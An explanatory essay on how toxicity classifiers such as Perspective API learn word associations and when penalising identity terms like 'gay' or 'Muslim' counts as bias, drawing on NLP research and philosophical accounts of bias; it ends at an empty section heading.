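# When a classifier's link between a word and toxicity is correct, and when it is bias

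## What does it mean for a classifier to associate a word with toxicity?

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores a text for how likely people are to judge it rude, hateful or abusive. News sites, forums and social media platforms use these scores to decide which comments to block and which to send to a human moderator. Developers usually train the model on many thousands of comments that people have labelled toxic or not toxic. From those comments it learns associations, which are tendencies to score a text higher or lower because it contains a certain word.

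Hardly anyone objects when a classifier raises a comment's toxicity score because it contains a slur, a word that people conventionally use to demean others as members of a group. But early classifiers also gave higher scores to comments that contained identity terms, which are descriptive and ordinarily inoffensive names for social groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Researchers call that bias. The classifiers learned both associations in the same way, from the same labelled comments, and it is not obvious what makes one right and the other wrong.

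### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critique that surveys 241 papers that study or use the tool.

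A website sends Perspective a sentence or a short comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The model has no information about who wrote the comment, who it was meant for or what came before it in the conversation, so the same words get the same score whether a friend or a stranger wrote them. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes, but most later research used only the toxicity score.

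Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Researchers outside Jigsaw use similar definitions. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), uses nearly the same wording to define toxicity as an umbrella term covering hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny and obscenity.

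Read strictly, the definition requires a comment to be both unpleasant and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's instructions let raters apply the label when a comment meets either condition. A rater who finds a swear word rude could therefore mark the comment toxic even if no reader would leave over it. Whether a comment drives someone away also depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic posts apparently hold some readers while they repel others.

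The classifier learns from labelled comments and is never given this definition. Developers collect the comments, often by searching for hateful keywords because toxic comments are otherwise scarce, then have people label them and train a model to predict the labels. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, so it has to infer the policy from what the comments labelled unsafe have in common. If those comments share a particular word, the model can use it as evidence, whether or not the raters had it in mind.

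Sources disagree about what a classifier's toxicity score means. Documentation that a user quotes on GitHub says that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and that the result does not match the agreement among raters, the severity of the comment, or how common toxicity is in any real setting.

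The even split can greatly change what a score means. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the half-and-half collection. Comments with that score are then toxic four times as often as not, so the text of the comment multiplies the odds of toxicity by four. Garg and colleagues cite a figure of no more than 3% for the share of tweets that are harmful. In a stream where 3% of comments are toxic, the odds start at 3 to 97, and multiplying by four gives 12 to 97, or a probability of about 11%.

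A site acts on a score only when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The Coral Project's comment software rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for asking writers whether they want to post, and 0.9 for alerting moderators. Researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also produces more false positives, inoffensive texts that the classifier flags. Discourse gives "I f*****g love you man" as an example of a post that its default settings would flag.

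### Frequent words and words that move the score

Suppose "Muslim" appears in high-scoring comments more often than chance would predict. The classifier may have learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, and raise the score wherever it appears. Or people who abuse Muslims may use the word in comments that would score high anyway because of their other words, so removing "Muslim" would not change the score. Only the first case is an association in the sense that matters here. Counting words cannot distinguish the two cases, but changing the word while leaving the rest of the sentence alone can. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) did this in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* by replacing "person" in short template sentences with each word they were studying.

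There is also the question of how often a word goes with the toxic label in the training data, before any model exists. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, measured this for a widely used collection of 86,000 tweets, of which people had labelled 32,000 toxic. Earlier work had mostly relied on a single list of "bad" words. Zhou and colleagues instead sorted their words by hand into three classes:

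- inoffensive mentions of minority identities, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim", which are not usually offensive but often occur in hateful statements;
- possibly offensive mentions of minority identities, a class that takes in slurs and outdated, objectifying names for groups, and also slurs with a reclaimed use (members of the targeted group say them to express pride or closeness), such as "queer" and "n\*gga";
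- possibly offensive words that name no group, which means profanity such as "f\*ck" and "sh\*t".

They then calculated how strongly the presence of a word from each class correlated with the toxic label, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.04 for inoffensive identity terms, 0.26 for possibly offensive identity terms and 0.67 for profanity.

Taken at face value, those numbers make slurs look like a much weaker sign of toxicity than swearing. They are not. Possibly offensive identity words occur in only about 4% of the tweets, and a rare word cannot correlate strongly with a label that covers 37% of them, however reliable a sign it is. The share of tweets with a given kind of word that carry the toxic label follows from the correlation *r*, the frequency *p* of the words and the overall toxic share *q*:

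share = *q* + *r* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) / *p*)

Roughly 98% of tweets with possibly offensive identity words are labeled toxic, as are about 93% of tweets with profanity, which occurs in about a quarter of the dataset. For inoffensive identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", the share is about 47%, so a tweet with one of these terms is somewhat more likely than the average tweet to be labeled toxic, but still more likely to be labeled non-toxic than toxic.

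The raters saw only the text of each tweet, without the profile or the surrounding conversation. The 98% therefore describes how they labeled the tweets, and some of those tweets may well have been friendly uses that raters without context took for attacks.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the words into the three classes themselves, drawing on linguistic research into rudeness rather than deriving the classes from the data. They say in a footnote that the sorting is subjective, and the word "possibly" in two of the class names reflects this subjectivity. Nothing in the tweets or the labels identifies "Muslim" as an inoffensive word that happens to attract abuse.

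### Four combinations, two of them errors

Ghosh and colleagues build this division into their method. They place each word on two axes. The descriptive axis records what the model does: an association is "causal" if the word moves the model's score, and "correlational" if the word is merely frequent in texts that score high. The other axis is prescriptive, meaning that it records a judgement about how the classifier ought to behave. A desirable association is one that the classifier ought to have by some stated standard, and an undesirable association is one that it ought not to have. Crossing the axes gives four cells, with the examples Ghosh and colleagues chose from Indian tweets:

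| | Desirable: the word ought to raise the score | Undesirable: the word ought not to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal:** the word does raise the score | "bastard" (correct) | "hindus" (error: the model penalises an inoffensive word) |
| **Correlational:** the word is frequent in high-scoring texts but does not raise the score | "madarchod", a Hindi term of abuse (error: the model misses an offensive word) | "indian" (correct) |

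In this table, "causal" means only that the word changes the model's score, not that it causes harm or would offend a human reader. In the bottom row, "madarchod" is listed under "desirable" because the model should associate it with toxicity, although it does not.

Both errors appear in scores that Ghosh and colleagues obtained from Perspective. "You are a Tamilian!" (a member of the Tamil people of southern India) scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for God's mercy on suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but replacing "muslims" with "people" lowered the score to 0.36. Other examples show the opposite error. "Madarchod, let it go!" scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent of "madarchod" scored 0.97. A complaint about "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists that blends "press" with "prostitute", scored only 0.18. Spelling the insult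 out as "prostitutes in the press" raised the score to 0.71.

A classifier can associate a word with toxicity without producing a false positive. A researcher who used the 0.7 threshold would have counted the Tamilian sentence as toxic, but a site on the Coral Project's default of 0.8 would have published it. The prayer would have passed at either threshold, even though one word nearly doubled its score. Such an association can go unnoticed until the rest of a comment is already a bit heated. Ghosh and colleagues found that words such as "muslim" and "feminist" shifted the score most in template sentences that started near the middle of the range, where a modest increase can push a sentence over a threshold.

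The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often Perspective made either mistake. They are also old, and the Hindi insult may well have scored higher in later years, since Perspective API's site now lists Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among its 18 languages. Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of test sentences with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A word's position on the descriptive axis is therefore specific to one model at one time.

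Whether a classifier associates a word with toxicity is also a matter of degree. Ghosh and colleagues offer "indian" as the harmless case, a word that is frequent in toxic tweets but does not change the score. Later in the same paper, "indian" appears with "muslim" and "feminist" in a group of words that did raise Perspective's scores. That would put it in the same cell as "hindus". Somebody has to decide how large a shift counts. More testing would help, because anyone with access to the model can measure a shift in its scores. But placing "hindus" in the right-hand column and "bastard" in the left takes a prescriptive judgement, which no measurement of the model can provide.

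### From labelled examples to written policies

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Platforms are turning to large language models that read a written policy along with the post and decide whether the post breaks it. OpenAI released two such models for anyone to use in October 2025. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would bring more advanced AI systems into content enforcement over the next few years without changing its Community Standards. The tools it has been testing run on large language models, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). OpenAI still uses small, fast classifiers of the older kind to choose which texts the slower model should examine, and it acknowledges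 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that works from the policy.

A written policy lets people read and dispute the prescriptive judgement. It can state, for example, that the name of a religion does not count against a comment. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the policy choose the definition. The model may also not follow the policy. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists inherent biases and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks of these models.

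## If the training data contain the correlation, why is learning it a bias?

An early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Its developers had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to those comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all the comments.

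Those percentages run from the label to the word. A classifier has to go the other way, from the word to the label, and Bayes' rule makes the conversion:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

Here P(toxic | "gay") is the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic, and P("gay" | toxic) is the share of toxic comments that contain "gay". The missing number is P(toxic), the share of all comments that are toxic. Dixon and colleagues give it for a test set of 31,866 comments from the same collection, where it was 9.6%. Assuming that the training comments were toxic at the same rate, the answer is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The same calculation works for other words on their list:

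| Word | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

About 640 training comments contained "gay", and raters had labelled about 370 of them toxic. The published frequencies are rounded, and the rounding of the 3% figure alone means the toxic share could be anywhere from 48% to 67%, but rounding cannot explain the gap between "gay" and "white". Someone who knew only that a talk page comment contained "gay" could reasonably guess that it was toxic.

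The classifier learned a correlation that is really in its data, so if its penalty for "gay" is a bias, "bias" has to mean more than getting the data wrong. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several other standards: whether the classifier is accurate about the world beyond its data, serves its designer's purpose, conforms to a norm, or harms people. A good standard should explain why the penalty for "gay" is wrong and the penalty for a slur is usually right. It should also give some guidance on swear words and on "queer", which some people hear as a slur and others use to name their own group.

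### Accuracy beyond the training data

A classifier can match its training data and still be wrong about the comments people will write next. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) answers the defence that models which learn stereotypes simply reflect reality. It points out that people mention heads more often than kidneys, but that doesn't make kidneys much rarer than heads. Wikipedia's talk pages may give a similarly distorted picture. A gay editor arguing about the article on a bridge has little reason to mention being gay, while someone who wants to insult another editor can use "gay" in any discussion.

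Whether learning the correlation is a bias also depends on where people use the classifier. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. Even if the car has no statistical bias relative to traffic in Pittsburgh, it has a lot relative to traffic in the whole United States, where its makers intend it to drive. Similarly, 58% may be about right for talk pages and far too high for a forum where gay teenagers ask each other for advice.

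Even on Wikipedia, 58% is an average. It is a sensible estimate for someone who knows only that a comment contains "gay", but the classifier could also use the rest of the comment, and the rest of "I am a gay man" gives no sign of hostility. Dixon and colleagues note that models of this type can use context. With so few examples, though, the model made no training errors that would have forced it to separate harmless uses from hostile ones, so it over-generalised.

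Philosophers call evidence underdetermining when it fits more than one conclusion. The 640 comments with "gay" may well fit both "this word is a bad sign" and "this word is a bad sign next to an insult", so something other than the evidence has to make the learner favour one of them. On the functional account of bias, which both Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, and the philosopher Louise Antony defend, a bias is whatever does this. Human vision, for instance, has a built-in bias toward assuming that light comes from above, which lets people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps and hollows. A learning algorithm without any such assumptions could not generalise at all, hence Johnson's slogan that "bias exists anywhere induction does". The account explains why no classifier can be free of bias, but it is deliberately neutral about which biases are bad.

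Judged by accuracy, a high toxicity score for "I am a gay man" is a mistake, because the sentence isn't toxic. But a high score is also a mistake for a person's report of having been called a slur, or for "I f\*\*\*\*\*g love you man", the friendly post that Discourse's default settings would flag. In each case, the classifier has learned that a word often appears in abuse, and it scores harmless uses of the word too high. The same penalty for "queer" could be accurate on one forum and inaccurate on another. We can call these scores wrong because they are inaccurate, but that is no reason to call the mistake about "gay" a bias and the mistake about friendly swearing only a mistake.

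The question is harder when the association is accurate. Suppose trolls have overrun a forum, and 98 of every 100 posts containing "gay" are abusive. Zhou and colleagues' data imply that roughly the same share of tweets containing slurs or other possibly offensive names for groups were labeled toxic. A classifier that blocked every forum post containing "gay" would almost always be right. Many people would still object because it would also block the two members who were only talking about their lives.

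Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, helps explain the objection. Suppose someone asks why Harvard has so few women scientists and is told that women want to be mothers. Antony accepts that polls support this generalisation, but argues that it is true only because injustice has deformed the reality it describes. Using it as an explanation also suggests that women's nature fixes the connection. Likewise, "Posts that mention gay people are usually abusive" could be true of the forum, but only because of how people there treat gay members.

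The learning process does not mark such cases out. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They used embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text and distinguished three kinds of association:

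- morally neutral, such as the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones;
- problematic, such as the association of European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones;
- merely accurate ("veridical"), such as the association of occupations with women, which closely tracked the actual share of women in 50 American occupations (a correlation of 0.90).

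The strength of an association did not indicate what kind it was. The same procedure gave an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects and 1.41 for the two sets of names.

An association can also fit more than one of the three descriptions. The association between occupations and gender is accurate, yet Caliskan and colleagues warn that software that screens job applications could produce prejudiced results if it absorbed cultural stereotypes. The association between "gay" and toxicity is both accurate for Wikipedia's talk pages and problematic.

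A classifier that judged every post correctly would let through the two blocked members of the imaginary forum, and they would have nothing to complain about. That is a reason to build classifiers that make better use of context, but it doesn't show that accuracy is enough. As long as a classifier makes any mistakes, its developers have to decide which ones to work hardest to avoid. Counting errors doesn't help them decide, because a blocked "I am a gay man" and a blocked friendly swear word each add one to the total.

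### The designer's purpose

Dixon and colleagues instead judge bias by what the developers intended the model to do. "Every machine learning model is designed to express a bias", they write, and a toxicity classifier's intended bias is to give toxic comments higher scores than other comments. If it also treats comments differently according to the gender of the people mentioned in them, that is an unintended bias, because its developers did not intend it to do so. Dixon and colleagues use "unfairness" separately, to mean the harm to society that may follow when somebody uses the model.

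Some words are easy to settle this way. Jigsaw wanted slurs to raise the score and did not want "gay" to raise it. Whether a penalty for swearing is intended depends on the project. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers rude comments, so the penalty is at least arguably intended there, but the developer of a classifier for adult gamers might not want it. Two research teams treated "queer" differently. Dixon and colleagues put it on a list of 51 common identity terms, which makes a penalty for it unintended, while Zhou and colleagues classed it as possibly offensive.

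Much therefore depends on the list of identity terms, which Dixon and colleagues drew up by hand. For their study, they define unintended bias narrowly, as a model performing better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. This method cannot detect bias involving a word that is not on the list, however often the model misclassifies comments containing it. They hoped that later work might find the affected terms automatically. But a program that searched for words over-represented in toxic comments would return slurs along with "gay", and somebody would still have to say which of them the developers had meant to penalise.

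The developers' purpose can also differ from the target they give the model. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, point out that an algorithm promotes whatever counts as success on the measure its developers chose. Jigsaw trained its model to reproduce raters' labels. Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity helped the model do that, and nothing in the training target discouraged it from using identity terms this way.

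Not every unintended association is a bias in the sense that worries people. Toxic comments on the talk pages tended to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found their models sensitive to length. If a model scored short, harmless comments as too toxic, that error would be as unintended as the penalty for "gay". The developers would want to fix it, but hardly anyone would call it discrimination.

A more serious objection is that a designer may intend something unjust. Suppose a forum's owner considers any mention of homosexuality disrespectful and tells the raters to label accordingly. The resulting classifier penalises "I am a gay man" as the owner wished, so it has no unintended bias. In Dixon and colleagues' terms, it can still be unfair, because calling a bias "intended" does not mean approving of it. This answers the objection, but only by appealing to a standard other than the owner's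 purpose.

### Departure from a norm

Danks and London use "bias" in an older and more neutral way, for any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. One fact can then be a bias by one standard and not by another. Women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, and both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on further facts about how people enter the two professions. Danks and London conclude that the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased is uninformative, because it leaves out which standard the algorithm departs from and whether the departure matters. (Blodgett and colleagues have made a similar demand of researchers who study bias in language technology, asking them to state their reasons.)

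The best-known philosophical version of this idea is in Kelly's *Bias* (2022), which treats a bias, in the critical sense, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. The norm is often one of symmetry, which requires treating like cases alike. "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" are alike in every respect that bears on toxicity, so a classifier that consistently scores the first as more toxic violates the norm. A slur and the ordinary name for the same group differ in a respect that does bear on toxicity. Anyone who merely wants to refer to the group can use the ordinary name, so a speaker who chooses the slur usually does so to demean.

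Antony's earlier work suggests how to tell which differences are relevant. According to Ayala-López's review of *Implicit Bias and Philosophy*, Antony's chapter "Bias: Friend or Foe?" (2016) recommends checking whether an association is reliable and, if it is, asking what connects the two things. A slur is associated with abuse because people conventionally use it to demean. "Gay" is associated with abuse largely because abusive people target gay people, though some also use the word as an insult. Antony traces many reliable but troubling associations to "a pattern of social inequalities that we can and ought to change". Both associations can come from the same hostility toward gay people and the same learning process. Antony accordingly argues that whether a bias is good or bad depends on the environment in which it operates, not on its origin.

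Kelly's definition seems to count a classifier that flags friendly swearing as biased, because the classifier departs systematically from the norm of judging comments correctly. Most people would just call it bad at its job. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* makes the same objection with a basketball referee who always penalises the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, even when the defender is at fault. The reviewer argues that the referee is incompetent but not biased, since he makes this mistake equally often for both teams. Kelly's general answer to such cases is that the definition is an explication, which aims to capture what is important about bias and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the departures are too large to be marginal.

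Symmetry alone would account for the referee, who treats both teams the same, but it would also allow a classifier to treat every group equally badly. The same review repeats a story about Vince Lombardi, the American football coach, who according to one of his players treated everyone alike, "just like dogs". A classifier could likewise raise the toxicity score as much for "straight" and "Christian" as for "gay" and "Muslim". It would be symmetric and have no unintended bias under Dixon and colleagues' definition, but it would make it hard for anyone to mention who they are.

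People can also disagree about which norms are genuine. One moderator may hold that nobody should have to read "queer" on a public forum, and another that people may call themselves what they like. Each will see a bias in the other's classifier. Johnson counts it as a strength of Kelly's account that it explains such disputes as the two sides applying different norms. The explanation doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the moderators need to argue about the norms themselves, because comparing error rates won't settle which norms are genuine.

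Sometimes two reasonable norms conflict. Danks and London discuss variables that ought not to carry information but do, as "gay" did on Wikipedia. A classifier that uses the word is not neutral between groups, but ignoring the word loses some information about which comments are toxic. No classifier could be unbiased by both standards, so the developers had to choose. Danks and London argue that it can be right to accept a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one, even by deliberately training a model on data that do not match the world. Dixon and colleagues did something similar when they added harmless Wikipedia text containing the affected words to the training data.

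Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" can be a neutral word. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that it has any sense that does not imply criticism. If Berker is right, the "intended bias" of a toxicity classifier is not a bias, and penalising a slur is just what the classifier is for. Kelly defends the neutral sense in *In Defense of Bias*, and also argues, against Johnson, that many typical biases are not responses to evidence that underdetermines the conclusion. The two versions of the "gay" example illustrate the disagreement between Kelly and Johnson. On Wikipedia, the classifier had too few comments to tell harmless uses from hostile ones, as in the cases Johnson describes. On the imaginary forum, the evidence about the word is almost as clear as it could be, yet something still seems wrong with penalising it.

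### Harm to people

The penalty on that forum may be wrong because it hurts people. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, argue that harm can be defined only where a system interacts with people, and that until then nobody can say whether a difference in its behaviour is unwanted. Some differences are useful. For example, a system that detects heart disease needs to account for a patient's sex and ethnicity.

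Dixon and colleagues show that whether a classifier treats people unfairly depends heavily on how a site uses its scores. They imagine three websites using the same classifier, which scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a site deletes every comment above the threshold, people can no longer easily discuss anything that involves the word. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and other comments later. If moderators review comments in groups but publish them all at once, the result may not be unfair to any writer.

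Harm explains better than accuracy why a mistake about "gay" is worse than a mistake about swearing. People of every kind swear, so the harm from over-flagging profanity seems to be widely spread, while over-flagging "gay" harms a group that already receives much of the abuse the classifier is supposed to catch. This can happen even if the classifier doesn't know who wrote a comment, because a word can stand in for the writer's identity, as "gay" does quite directly in "I am a gay man". Johnson describes an admissions officer who judges applicants by test scores alone and never sees their gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, the officer's decisions may still be biased against women, with the scores standing in for gender. Johnson's earlier *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) examines how such biases can emerge from apparently innocent processing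 of information.

One difficulty with a harm standard is that it may condemn an accurate model. On the imaginary forum, the association between "gay" and abuse is real, and a developer could reasonably complain that critics want the classifier to ignore a fact because they dislike it. But Van der Wal and colleagues do not object to systems that use facts about groups, and in the heart disease example, a doctor's patients benefit from such a system. The forum's classifier is objectionable because it makes gay members bear the consequences of the trolls' behaviour, which an accurate association does not justify on its own.

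However, the penalty can also prevent harm. If Wikipedia had deleted every training comment containing "gay", it would have removed about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones, which seems like too many harmless comments to lose. On the forum, the same rule would remove 98 abusive posts for every two harmless ones, and many of the people it spared from reading abuse would be gay. Members who are tired of the abuse might well vote for it. Whether the penalty is justified then depends on the alternatives. If another classifier can catch nearly as much abuse by looking at the rest of each post, the harm to the two blocked members is avoidable. If none can, the forum has to choose between silencing a few of its gay members and leaving all of them exposed to the abuse.

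Because the effects of a model's bias on fairness vary with how people use the model, Dixon and colleagues try to reduce unintended bias in the model itself, in a way that improves fairness across a broad range of uses. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly argue that knowing a model's internal biases helps people anticipate trouble in new settings, although they add that those expectations still need testing. One reason for caution is that the test Caliskan and colleagues devised for word embeddings does not seem to predict biases in the tasks people later use the embeddings for.

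For slurs, a high score usually prevents more harm than it causes, though it can also silence people who are reporting abuse. "Queer" is harder, because penalizing it protects readers who have been insulted with it but hinders people who use it to describe themselves, and both may belong to the same group. Two developers could agree completely on how people use the word and still weigh those harms differently. In politics, people with different values can sometimes support the same policy, but Fazelpour and Danks argue that this seldom happens with algorithms, because different values almost always lead to different targets for the model to learn. The two developers would therefore probably build different classifiers.

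## Should any single word be enough to make a comment toxic?

Researchers in language technology usually call the association between "gay" and toxicity a spurious correlation. They mean that the word and the toxic label are correlated in the training data, but a model shouldn't rely on the word. The term doesn't explain why a model shouldn't, or why few people apply the term to slurs, which correlate with the toxic label much more strongly.

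Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. By this rule, the link between a slur and toxicity is as spurious as the link between "gay" and toxicity, and no word should be enough on its own to make a comment toxic.

### Every word under suspicion

Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviewers mostly use it as praise, so a model can do well by treating it as a sign of a favourable review. But a reviewer can also write that a film was far from amazing, or use the word sarcastically, and a competent reader looks at the rest of the review before deciding. To test whether a machine can do the same, Gardner and colleagues want data in which no word gives the answer away. With two labels, this means that

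P(label | word) = 0.5

for every word, so that all the information lies in how the words combine.

Real datasets are nothing like this. To model why, Gardner and colleagues imagine a collector who draws from perfectly balanced sentences but throws some away. If the collector rejects a share *r* of the harmless sentences that contain a certain word, the toxic share of the sentences kept with that word is 1 / (2 − *r*), which is 50% when none are rejected. To reach the roughly 98% inferred from Zhou and colleagues' tweets for slurs and similar words, the collector would have to reject about 98% of the harmless sentences. Collecting more sentences in the same way does not change the skew.

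Slurs would probably correlate with toxicity even in a complete record of what people write, because people who aren't attacking anyone mostly avoid them. On Gardner and colleagues' view, the correlation would still be spurious, because it reflects how often people use a word in different ways, not how sentences get their meaning.

Requiring that no single word be enough to decide a label is reasonable for a test of understanding but odd for a moderation tool, because most forum owners want comments sorted. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to sort film reviews accurately, and misleading only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

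Gardner and colleagues also allow an exception. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to a noun. A phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have", because English permits that only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions, and they do not count this near-perfect correlation as an artefact. So a correlation is apparently justified if it comes from a rule of the language rather than from speakers' habits. Anyone who thinks that contempt is part of what a slur means could claim the same exception for slurs.

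Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all words alike, because some words affect the label while others are only correlated with it. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence just as favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" turns it into a complaint. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would never change the label. Here, the sentiment is invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing".

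Invariance is a different property from the one Gardner and colleagues ask for, and neither guarantees the other. Eisenstein shows this with a small artificial grammar. Suppose there are equal numbers of pizza and sushi reviews, and that 75% of the pizza reviews and 25% of the sushi reviews are favourable. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change any reviewer's opinion of the food. Suppose also that half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation such as "wasn't". "Delicious" then appears equally often in praise ("was delicious") and in complaints ("wasn't delicious"), so by itself it does not help predict the label. Yet swapping it for "disappointing" would reverse the opinion in every review that contains it.

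Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of a spurious correlation requires knowledge of what the words do in the sentence. Eisenstein would focus on words that help predict a label without affecting it, because those correlations are the most likely to fail in other settings. For example, people's feelings about pizza vary from place to place, while the meaning of "amazing" hardly changes.

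This separates "gay" from a slur better than Gardner and colleagues' rule does. How often "gay" appears in abuse depends on the forum, while a slur can insult people anywhere. But "gay" is not quite like "pizza", because in some sentences it affects whether the sentence is toxic. Changing "gay people" to "Mondays" in "I hate gay people" makes the sentence no longer toxic, although changing "gay" to "tall" in "I am a gay man" has no effect on toxicity.

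### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for words that have little in common. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review. Others are necessary for the label but not sufficient, such as "not" when the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. If "not" were blanked out, a reader couldn't tell whether the sentences conflict. A good model should ignore the director's name but use "not", without predicting a contradiction every time the word appears.

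To make the distinction exact, Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let X be the word in a certain position and Y the label, and write Y(X = x) for the label that the text would have with the word x in that position and everything else unchanged. The probability of necessity of x for the label y is

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

and the probability of sufficiency is

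PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y ).

A word's necessity is the chance that replacing it would remove the label, among texts that contain the word and have the label. Its sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label, among texts that have neither. Both depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average over many texts to get one pair of values for a word.

The usual definition of hate speech requires an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or religion. "I hate women" meets this definition, but "I hate oranges", "I hate Mondays" and "I hate surprises" don't, so the necessity of "women" for the label "hate speech" is high in this sentence. It is a little below 1 because the replacement might name another protected group, such as "immigrants" or "Muslims", and the sentence would still be hate speech.

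The sufficiency of "women" for hate speech measures how often sentences that don't mention women become hateful when the word is put in. "I hate oranges" becomes "I hate women", which is hate speech. But "I live with two dogs" becomes "I live with two women", and "I love oranges" becomes "I love women", and neither is hateful. Far more sentences resemble these two than resemble "I hate oranges", so the sufficiency of "women" is low. It would be much higher if every original sentence began with "I hate", so a figure for sufficiency means little without a description of the texts used to calculate it.

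Joshi and colleagues define how spurious a word is as 1 − PS. They admit that this definition, taken strictly, makes almost every word spurious, since context can nearly always change a word's effect. They agree with Gardner and colleagues to that extent, but the two groups disagree about what a model should do. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model's output should depend on a word if the word is necessary, and that this dependence is a fault only when the model neglects the other words that matter.

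Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses access to a necessary clue. In the contradiction task, heavy overlap between the words of two sentences is informative but far from decisive. The researchers trained a model on balanced data and then gradually erased the information about overlap from its internal representations. Its accuracy on the hardest group of examples dropped sharply. When they erased the information about an irrelevant clue in the same way, a "!!" they had planted at the end of some sentences, accuracy hardly changed.

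An identity term in hate speech is more like the overlap than the exclamation marks. A classifier that could not see identity terms would treat both "I hate women" and "I hate oranges" as "I hate" followed by a blank, so it would have to flag both or neither. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) criticizes earlier attempts to reduce bias on these grounds, because most of them encouraged a classifier to pay less attention to identity terms. A better rule for hate speech than ignoring identity terms is to let them contribute to the verdict but not decide it.

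### What older classifiers did with "women" and "Muslims"

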